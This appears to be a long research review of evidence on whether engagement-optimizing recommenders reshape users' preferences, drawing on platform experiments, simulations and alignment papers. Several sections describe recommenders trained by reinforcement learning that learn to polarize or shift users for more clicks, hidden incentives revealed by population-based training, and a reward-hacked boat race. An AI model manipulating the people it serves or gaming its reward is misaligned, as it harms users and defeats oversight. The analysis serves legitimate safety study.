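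In the final month, the group of Pandora listeners with the fewest ads listened 1.8% more than the control group, and the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Roughly 40% of that reduction came from people who had stopped using Pandora, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days they used it.

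These effects grew for about a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues calculate that a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

This gives a rough estimate of how fast people adjust. If a third of the eventual shift appears within six weeks, then 1 − *r*⁶ = 1/3 in the weekly model, so *r* is about 0.935. The shift would then reach 97% of its full size after a year, which is close to what happened. If political attitudes changed at the same speed, the limit of about 0.03 SD after six weeks in Meta's feed experiments would imply a total effect of at most about 0.09 SD. But irritation with ads may well build up at a different speed from hostility to a political party.

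The groups in Pandora's test were still hearing different numbers of ads when the researchers measured their listening, so we can't tell how many people would have returned if the ads had gone back to normal. More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free version, apparently because they wanted the music as much as before but disliked the interruptions.

### When the long-run result differs from the short-run one

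Tests of ranking have produced similar surprises. Cunningham and colleagues collected these examples from company statements, leaked documents and books:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some measures of quality from a random group's ranking | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group |
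| YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and added watch time | Clicks fell | More people kept coming back |
| Facebook gave people a mostly chronological feed | After ten days, time spent was down 3% | It was still falling when the test ended |

The first three rows suggest that people get tired of low-quality material they can't resist at first. This resembles ads blindness, since people who keep seeing clickbait may learn to ignore it or stay away. The accounts in these rows are brief and second-hand, mostly without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and companies have an obvious reason to publicize cases where treating users well was profitable.

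Facebook found that sending fewer notifications improved both satisfaction and long-term use, according to Smashing Magazine's *Design Guidelines For Better Notifications UX* (2025). On Instagram, Meta (2022) used a model to estimate how much each notification would change a person's behaviour, instead of how likely the person was to click on it. Someone who was about to open the app anyway doesn't need a reminder. Meta sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

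Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalizing repetitive notifications reduced the number of notifications and raised their click rate. The higher click rate alone is weak evidence that people were better off. If ten notifications get one click and the company drops four that nobody would have clicked on, the rate rises from 10% to 17% even though people click as often as before.

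Despite these results, Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people return more often overall than a chronological feed does, and the fourth row of the table supports this. Several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users continued to spend much less time on the platform. On Twitter, users in a chronological-feed group started in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a 2022 paper.

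This is probably the best evidence for the usual defence of engagement, that people return to things they value. The comparison is slightly unfair to the chronological feed, because commercial rankings also include measures of quality, which may account for some of the difference. A more basic problem with the defence is that people may return to things that do them very little good.

### How use can rise while value falls

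Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, present a simple model in which this happens without any change in preferences. A person looks at a series of posts. While she is interested, each post is worth *v* to her on average, but looking at it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, she would like to leave, but each post has a probability *p* of making her go on to the next one impulsively. They call *p* "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of a bowl of potato chips.

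The expected length of a visit, in posts, is

*1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

and its expected value to her is

*(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).*

In each formula, the first part covers the posts she wants to see and the second those she sees on impulse. She visits only if she expects the total value to be positive.

Suppose that *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and that the platform gradually switches to more moreish posts.

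| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last eight posts and have a value of −0.5, so she stays away. Her reflective preferences are the same in every row, and only the posts differ.

A platform that looked only at visit length would see steady improvement until she quit. The platform could also have raised her visits from five posts to seven by finding posts that held her interest for longer. With *q* = 6/7 and *p* = 0, she sees seven posts and gets a value of 3.5, seven times as much as in the third row. A company that measures only visit length can't tell these two cases apart, even if it sincerely wants to make its users happy.

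In this model, a long-run holdout would detect the outcome in the last row, where the user leaves, but might miss the one in the third row, where she gets a fifth of the original value and still comes back. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that she correctly predicts how her visits will go. If she is too optimistic, she may keep returning even when the visits make her worse off.

The model is theoretical, and one way to test how far real feeds resemble its third row is to ask people about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a February 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users. Each person saw a mix of the top ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

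Asked what they wanted to see, people rated Twitter's ranked tweets slightly higher than unranked ones overall (by 0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). The overall gain is small for a system that greatly increases the time people spend, but the result is much better than one would expect if the system mainly exploited their impulses.

The researchers also simulated a feed that picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. The share of tweets expressing hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed. The study covers a single moment for each person, so it can't show whether the ranking had changed what anyone wanted.

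### Using people's answers to rank posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed people about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Few people see any given survey, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between the predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

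Even such weak predictions can affect a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell 12%. In 2022 it used a model that predicted what people would dislike, based partly on how often they clicked the "X" that hides a post. People then rated posts as worth their time 3.3% more often or more highly than a control group did. Multiple platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with people staying on the platform long term, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

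It is much harder to change how people feel in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and those from whom it was withheld for six months.

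Few people ever change their settings, so settings are a limited guide to what people want. According to a 2021 internal Meta document, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides the number of likes, while 35% left it on when it was the default. Neither number is a good estimate of how many people want to hide likes, because most people seem to accept the default.

The document became public through Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta. The figures are Meta's own measurements, but Massachusetts selected the document to support its case, and the state's allegations are not court findings.

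### Habit as a lasting change

Habit is the strongest candidate for a durable change in what users want. In economic models of habit, using something today makes a person more inclined to use it tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this out of their model, where a long visit on Monday has no effect on how strongly posts tempt the user to keep scrolling on Tuesday. They note that models of addiction add this link.

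In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for the link by paying some people to use social media less for a limited period. Those people continued to use it less after the payments stopped. This comes close to the washout test, because by then the paid and unpaid groups had the same apps and incentives. The 2020 deactivation experiment found the same pattern on Facebook and Instagram.

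The simplest explanation is that a break weakens the habit that regular use maintains. But as with deactivation, people may instead have learned that they didn't miss much, or they may have come back to a worse feed.

Whether a habit counts as a want depends on what the person thinks of it. "Digital Addiction" also gave some people a tool for limiting their future screen time, and they substantially reduced their use. Someone who opens an app every morning and also sets a limit on it has acquired an urge she would prefer to be weaker. Feeds may well create such urges in many people, and a company would be wrong to count her return visits as satisfaction.

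But neither experiment isolated the effect of ranking, and friends, notifications and boredom could sustain a habit on a chronological feed too. On Facebook's mostly chronological feed, time spent was still falling after ten days. Ranking may help maintain the habit, but people may also have gradually discovered that the new feed was dull. Even a strong habit of opening Facebook doesn't determine which posts a person prefers once she is there, so it would be a different change from the one Russell describes.

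## Whether a system that picks the next item has any incentive to change its users

Whether feeds create habits is a separate question from why they would. Russell thinks the cause is that training a system to get clicks favours systems that change their users. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the training counts only the response to the next item or later responses as well.

### Two objectives and three items

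A myopic recommender is one whose training rewards only the response to the next item. Let *r₁* be that response (1 for a click and 0 for no click), *r₂* the response to the item after it, and so on. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest

*E[r₁],*

which is the expected response to that item alone. A long-horizon recommender picks the item with the highest

*E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],*

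where the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later responses count. If *γ* is 0, the two objectives are the same.

Suppose a user is about to see two items and normally clicks on 30% of what she sees. The system can start with any of these:

| First item | Chance of a click on it | Chance of a click on the next item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
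| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

If only A and B are available, the myopic system picks A, because 0.30 is more than 0.25. A system that counts both clicks equally picks B, giving up 0.05 clicks now to gain 0.20 later. Any system with *γ* above 0.25 would also pick B. The resulting change in the user is an incentivized shift, meaning one that the training objective rewards.

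If C is also available, the myopic system picks it solely for the immediate click, but the user still changes as much as she would have with B. This change is a side-effect shift, meaning one that nothing in the objective rewards.

To distinguish the two kinds of shift, we have to ask, much as reallyeli did, what the system would have recommended if its choices didn't affect the user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turns this into a definition. A system exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In that world, B would be worth 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, and the long-horizon system would switch to A. C would be worth 0.65, and both systems would still pick it.

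The long-horizon objective also rewards later clicks equally, whatever causes them. B might change the user's tastes, teach her a fact, or lead her to follow a new account. It might also reveal something about her that improves the system's next guess, without changing her at all. An incentive to raise later clicks is therefore broader than an incentive to change what people want.

The effect of B in this example is also very large. zdgroff objected that real effects would be too small to matter. Suppose B raises the chance of later clicks from 30% to 30.1%. It would take 50 later items to make up for the 0.05 clicks lost at the start. If the effect fades by 5% with each item, the total gain never exceeds 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 clicks, so B is never worth showing. Even when B is worth showing, an experiment would need about 3.3 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting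 the effect. The largest platforms have enough users to detect such an effect for a broad category of content, but not for most individual posts.

### How the incentive can return

Keeping a recommender myopic does not always stop it from learning to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is present, because changing users would improve performance, and one that is revealed, because the training process can learn to act on it. Myopic training normally hides the incentive, but other parts of the training process can reveal it.

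They demonstrated this with a simple game in which a program chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic program should still defect, because defecting always gives a higher score in the current round.

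With ordinary myopic training, which counts only the current round, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one's own training was still myopic. Programs that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied them. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent copying.

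One myopic method sometimes failed even without an outer loop, cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds in three of five runs. The program rarely changed its behaviour, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. That earlier cooperation raised its score, but the method wrongly attributed the good score to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing a topic makes people more interested in it and that people use the service more when they like what they see. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. Greater accuracy could explain some of this drift, since an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. But among recommenders with the same accuracy, the outer loop produced more drift when accuracy was above 60% and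 less when it was below. The simulation shows that selection can amplify a drift that the researchers built in, not that real readers drift this way.

Companies also have outer loops, in which engineers test many versions of a recommender and keep those that perform best. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a typical case at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In a one-week test on 10% of users in three parts of the service, a new model raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41%. The company considers even a 0.1% gain worthwhile.

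Suppose a company tests two myopic recommenders whose different prediction errors lead one to show item A and the other to show item B. The recommender that shows A scores higher if the test counts only the first click, but the one that shows B scores higher if it counts both. In the second case, the engineers may launch B's recommender without learning that it did better by changing users. Users normally stay with one version throughout such a test, so each version's score includes the effects of any changes it causes in them.

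Long-run tests, which are good at catching clickbait, can therefore also favor a ranking that makes people easier to please. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each program to a different copy of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation. A company could do something similar by assigning users to a different version of the ranking every day, but its test would then no longer catch clickbait.

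It is unclear how strongly companies' tests favor systems that change users. Population-based training automatically and repeatedly copies the winning program's internal parameters. In company tests, engineers usually choose between a few versions that they designed for other reasons, and any benefit from changing users is mixed with the effects of many other differences between those versions. This selection is probably much weaker, although large platforms run many tests.

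The incentive can also return through the scoring formula. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a myopic algorithm will make the best long-run choices if its reward includes a bonus for the future value of the state each item leaves the user in. With this bonus, B's score in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. A team that adds a good prediction of future visits to its ranking formula could therefore create a long-horizon incentive, even if the rest of the system optimizes only for the next item.

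### Simulations in which changing users pays

Two well-known simulations show what a long-horizon recommender might do if its users were easy to change. In one, Carroll, Russell and colleagues represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The simulation therefore assumed Russell's premise that predictable users are more valuable.

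The simulated users also adjusted their own preferences at each step, moving towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy while giving some weight to what they already liked. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole run. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

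| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving people's preferences far from where they began. Judged by their original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender moved people's preferences in the same direction, but less far. The myopic system in the earlier example similarly changed its user by choosing C.

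Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this. Their result therefore supports the logic of Russell's argument but gives little evidence of how often its conditions hold.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on posts from their own side. The recommender learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total reward each choice will eventually bring.

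The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked on but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave centrists what they liked because it couldn't polarize them.

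A recommender can gain clicks overall by first showing posts that a user is unlikely to click on. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose eight right-wing posts raise the chance for left-wing posts to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Showing those eight instead of left-wing posts loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, but each left-wing post afterwards brings in an extra 0.35. The recommender makes up the loss after seven such posts, so the strategy increases expected clicks in a run of 30 posts but reduces them in a run of 10.

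A much simpler policy got similar rewards by recommending at random for ten posts and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training produced a policy that polarized people even though a safer one earned nearly as much. But the similar rewards also suggest that polarizing people had only a small advantage. The researchers deliberately used a simple kind of Q-learning that is certain to find the best policy eventually. A commercial system that learns from noisy data has no such guarantee and might miss a small advantage.

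The simulation also depends on its assumption that exposure to opposing views makes people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research that found such an effect, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. But in Levy's Facebook experiment, news from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party. If that is the more typical reaction, a system that showed people posts they dislike would lose clicks and gain nothing.

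### Psychological grounds for the assumptions

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues object that many such simulations lack a psychological foundation. Carroll and colleagues took their model from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences but, according to Curmei and colleagues, didn't discuss whether that theory applies to recommender users. Curmei and colleagues also criticize a model in which a user's interest in one kind of content can grow without limit, which isn't plausible.

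They suggest starting from effects that psychologists have already documented:

- Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often. In the model, each item moves a person's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards that item.
- Operant conditioning: people come to prefer content that turns out better than they expected and to avoid content that turns out worse.
- Hedonic adaptation: people's reactions return to a baseline. In the model, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back at each step, whatever the system recommends.

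If mere exposure moves people's preferences a tenth of the remaining distance toward an item each time they see it, ten showings move them 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the way. A recommender optimizing for the long term could then gain by training people to like whatever is easiest to supply. If hedonic adaptation were the only effect, recommendations wouldn't change anybody's preferences, so the recommender would gain nothing by trying to change them. The earlier weekly model of fading shifts makes a similar assumption.

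Psychology experiments suggest that exposure can make people like something more or less. Curmei and colleagues cite one in which each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. Both experiments provide little evidence about the effects of using a feed for months. Curmei and colleagues haven't tested their models on data from a real recommender, and they acknowledge that their model of operant conditioning makes preferences swing back and forth in a way they haven't found in the psychological literature.

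One of their simulations tested a recommender that suggests only items in the direction a user's preferences have recently moved. This would be a bad policy if preferences were fixed. But when mere exposure changed users' preferences, it got more engagement than a standard recommender. Users also consumed more varied content, because it kept pushing them towards new things. A company that used diversity as a safeguard would therefore consider this system an improvement.

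### Remedies and the choice of a baseline

Carroll and colleagues propose penalizing a recommender for moving people's preferences outside a "trust region" around shifts that seem safe. To measure how much of a policy's engagement depends on changing people, they compare how much people like what they choose with how much they would have liked it if their preferences had followed a safe path. They use two safe paths. One keeps people's original preferences, and the other follows the preferences people would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts.

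The last row of the earlier table shows that the penalty worked in simulation. But it reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies that value a gain of 0.1% would accept it. The penalty also requires an estimate of preferences that nobody can observe. When the researchers estimated them with a model trained on past choices, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the estimated scores were too high. Measured against users' original preferences, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender had an estimated score of 1.28 and a true score of −0.08.

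Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences instead of penalizing the change. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A system can have an incentive to control people's preferences only if a path of arrows runs from its choice, through those preferences, to its reward. Their method calculates the reward as though the choice had no effect on preferences, but still counts its other effects.

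In the earlier example, this means valuing the second click at 0.30 whatever the system shows first, which removes the incentive to change the user. B is then worth 0.55, less than A at 0.60. But C is worth 0.65, so the system still picks C and the user still changes.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm. They give the example of a user who is most interested in content that also happens to radicalize him. When they tested the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, it slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

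Both remedies need a baseline for how a person's preferences would have developed otherwise, and every candidate has problems:

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at the start | People change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who develops an interest in politics would keep getting few political posts. |
| Preferences after random recommendations | A random feed also influences people. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, it moved users towards the other of the two points on the circle. |
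| Preferences under a trusted policy | Somebody has to decide which policy to trust, and then simulate its effects on people. |
| A forecast of how preferences normally develop | The forecast would have to come from people who mostly use recommenders already. |

Beyond a single step, the path-specific method requires knowing how a user would respond after seeing B if her preferences had developed as though she had seen A. Nobody ever observes that combination, even in an experiment, so researchers have to simulate it or make further assumptions. A baseline can also penalize changes that people welcome, such as a folk fan's new love of symphonies.

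### How far ahead real systems optimize

Some commercial recommenders do count later responses. YouTube has used reinforcement learning to select candidate videos, training the system on records of what earlier versions had recommended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one improvement to this method raised watch time by 0.85%, but notes that YouTube didn't test the system without credit for later responses. The gain might therefore come entirely from the other changes, which led the system to choose a wider range of videos.

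*Horizon* (2018), Facebook's paper on its reinforcement learning software, describes using the method for notifications. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports that the rewards reflected people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent. Such a system could earn more reward without changing which posts people like, either by getting them into the habit of opening the app or by sending fewer notifications, if too many make people ignore them.

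Kuaishou's recommender comes closest to the kind of system that worries critics. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained it to get users to return to the app (retention). They report that the method has long been in full use at Kuaishou and has consistently improved retention. They note that a return visit is hard to attribute to any one video because it follows many. The objective rewards anything that brings people back, including better videos, stronger habits and new tastes, and the reported gains don't show which of these was responsible.

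Newer models can treat a series of recommendations as a single sequence. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses such a model to maximize the total discounted reward over a session. By contrast, the ranking formula that X published in 2026 adds up predicted responses to each post, so it doesn't account for later rewards unless the company chose the weights with later behaviour in mind.

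Looking much further ahead is technically difficult. A system that learns from an older system's records has to give more weight to sequences it would be more likely to produce itself, which it does by multiplying together a ratio for every step. If the new system is 1.2 times as likely as the older one to make each choice in a sequence, that sequence gets a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, after 20 steps and about 80 million after 100. A handful of records can then dominate the training. Ignoring some of the ratios reduces this problem but biases the system's estimates of long-run effects.

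A session usually lasts minutes or hours, and people who use an app regularly return to it within hours or days. Over these periods, a recommender can be rewarded for strengthening a habit or for introducing a series that someone will keep watching. The periods are too short for it to be rewarded for accepting a loss now in exchange for a gain years later. Someone's politics could still change slowly, but each step would have to benefit the recommender soon afterwards or be a side effect of showing the person what they were already likely to click on.

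## What small effects imply for optimizers that learn from human feedback

Few optimizers have learned from as many people, or for as long, as the large recommenders. People who worry about more capable AI therefore look to them for evidence of what happens when a system learns from human feedback. Russell sees a warning. An optimist could look at the small effects in the experiments and argue as follows:

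1. Engagement optimizers had the scale, the data and the years they needed to reshape their users.
2. The changes that researchers have measured are small.
3. People's responses are therefore hard for an optimizer to corrupt.
4. A proxy that those responses keep correcting can therefore stay close to what people value.

The evidence supports the beginning of this argument better than the end.

### Whether recommenders had a fair chance to reshape users

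*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Vendrov and Nixon, called the effort behind recommenders one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world. But thousands of engineers directed that effort at increasing clicks, time spent and daily users. Most training didn't reward recommenders for changing users' preferences, and platforms knew little about those preferences beyond what users clicked on. The lack of large changes is therefore weak evidence about what a system would do if its training rewarded them.

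Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues write that steering people towards a chosen outcome is already fairly simple, because a developer can reward the system for that outcome. They think it is much harder to stop a system from influencing people as a side effect.

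An optimist can reply that companies did select for changes in users, even if only by accident. They kept the rankings that did best in tests, some of which lasted months, and Kuaishou directly rewarded its algorithm for return visits. If changing users quickly had greatly improved these results, some of these companies would probably have found a way to do it.

This reply works less well for changes that take years. zdgroff pointed out that an algorithm has to recommend many videos to expose someone to an influence for a long time, and that the clicks on those videos should matter far more to its reward than their eventual effect on the person. That makes a long campaign to change someone unlikely. The record therefore probably contains few such campaigns, so we can't learn from it whether one would succeed.

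Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader doubt in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post. One of the two had written that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can already produce new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. If he is right, neither harm from recommenders nor its absence would show whether a system that can plan is dangerous.

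### Average effects and the largest possible ones

The measured effects are small, and some early critics have softened their claims. Vendrov and Nixon originally blamed recommenders for political radicalization and harm to relationships. In October 2021, they added a note agreeing with Shah that the evidence for such harms was weak and speculative.

However, most of the experiments estimate the average effect of a ranking that a company already used, or of a few that researchers designed. An optimizer rewarded for changing people would search for the rankings with the largest effects. Suppose the effects of 1,000 rankings follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 SD. The largest effect would typically be about 0.10 SD. Searching a million rankings would raise this only to about 0.15 SD.

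Personalization could produce larger effects. If a kind of post moves half of its readers 0.1 SD to the left and the other half 0.1 SD to the right, an experiment will find an average effect of zero. But a system that learned which readers are in which half could move all of them in the same direction.

The optimist's best reply is that people have already tried to change users on purpose, with little effect. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) discusses how to build recommenders that reduce polarization. The five rankers in the later Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced it by only about 0.03 SD, which is evidence that large effects aren't easy to find. But researchers chose those rankers by judgement and didn't train any of them on people's attitudes. They were also trying to make people friendlier, and making them more hostile may be easier.

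### How small pushes add up

The total effect also depends on how long each change lasts. Suppose a feed pushes people's attitudes in the same direction by 0.03 SD every half-year, about the smallest effect Meta's feed experiments could have detected. If nothing fades, the 20 pushes over ten years add up to 0.6 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 73rd percentile. If half of the accumulated shift fades in each period, the total levels off at 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 SD, and the same person ends up at about the 52nd percentile.

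More generally, if a fraction *f* fades each half-year, the total after *n* half-years is

*0.03 × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / f.*

| Share that fades each half-year | Total after one year | Total after ten years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.060 SD | 0.60 SD | No limit |
| 5% | 0.059 SD | 0.38 SD | 0.60 SD |
| 10% | 0.057 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 25% | 0.053 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| 50% | 0.045 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |

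The largest total is ten times the smallest after ten years, but after one year they differ by only 0.015 SD, too little for a trial with 10,000 people per group to detect. Even a year-long experiment of that size could therefore leave the ten-year total almost completely uncertain, unless the researchers also followed people after the treatment ended.

We have only indirect evidence of how fast the effects of feeds fade. If political attitudes adjusted as quickly as Pandora's listeners did to extra ads, about 83% of a shift would fade in half a year and the total shift would never reach 0.04 SD. But on X, attitudes didn't detectably move back in the seven weeks after people left the ranked feed, which is compatible with no fading.

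An optimist can also object that the pushes may not all go the same way, since platforms keep changing their rankings and the news changes too. If each push of 0.03 SD were equally likely to go in either direction, 20 of them would typically leave a person only 0.03 × √20 = 0.13 SD from where she started, even if none faded. This objection seems fair for political opinions but less convincing for anything that consistently raises engagement, such as a habit of opening the app, because optimizing for the company's metrics would push people in the same direction every time.

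### Responses that move and responses that don't

In most of the experiments, people's feelings about the political parties hardly changed. But recommenders usually learn from clicks, follows, ratings and return visits instead, and some of these changed more. Switching on X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed, leaving Facebook for several weeks made people use it less afterwards, and seeing a predicted rating moved people's own ratings closer to it.

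Party identity may be one of the hardest things to change in an adult. Someone who would never switch parties may still pick up a habit of checking her phone at breakfast, or follow 20 new accounts because a feed showed them to her. Her resistance to political persuasion is therefore poor evidence that her clicks are hard to influence.

Feedback can also be wrong without any lasting change in the person. For example, seeing a predicted rating for a film can inflate the rating someone gives it, and that inflated rating stays in their profile.

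The optimist can reply that people's responses sometimes become more useful when they change. Google, for example, learned from ads blindness that it was showing bad ads. The new follows on X may also have reflected tastes people already had. Researchers have good evidence that a few weeks of a different feed seldom changes people's feelings about political parties much. They have much less evidence about habits, and very little about whether people would endorse the habits they acquire.

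### When the influenced person gives the feedback

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model a system that can change the people who judge it. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*. They add a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ*, so the same person may later give a different reward for the same action. They call reward functions that the system can change in this way "influenceable".

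The developer then has to choose which version of the person to satisfy. A recommender that maximizes clicks over many steps uses her judgement at each moment, so it maximizes

*R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …,*

where *R(θₜ)* is the reward for step *t* as judged by the person at that step. A system that learns her preferences once and never updates them uses *θ₀* throughout.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, one exposure is worth −100 in total, two are worth 0 and three are worth 100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Bob gives honest feedback at every step, and after the first exposure his ratings reward the system for continuing.

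Sticking to Bob's original preferences avoids this only if the developer learned them before Bob's conversion. A developer who first asks him afterward will build a system that keeps him a conspiracy theorist and draws him back if he later changes his mind. Retraining it on new feedback may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. This is the most serious possibility for the optimist's argument, since repeated correction would then preserve the mistake.

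Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose and find problems with all of them. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, that rules out everything except inaction. Each of the other seven can produce a system that some version of the person would rate as worse than no system. The mathematics can't determine which version should count. They note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

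Bob's preferences, however, reverse completely after a single exposure. The experiments found nothing like this, and the paper offers its examples only as proof that such failures are possible. Its general theorem also applies to a person who can never change back. In that case, any lasting gain in average reward will eventually outweigh the reward lost by influencing her, if the system looks far enough ahead. If the change fades, the gain is limited and may never make up for that loss. The paper's outlook is cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

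### Proxies that fail without changing anyone

A proxy could be wrong from the start even if people's responses were impossible to corrupt. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a system that was supposed to complete a boat race but was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

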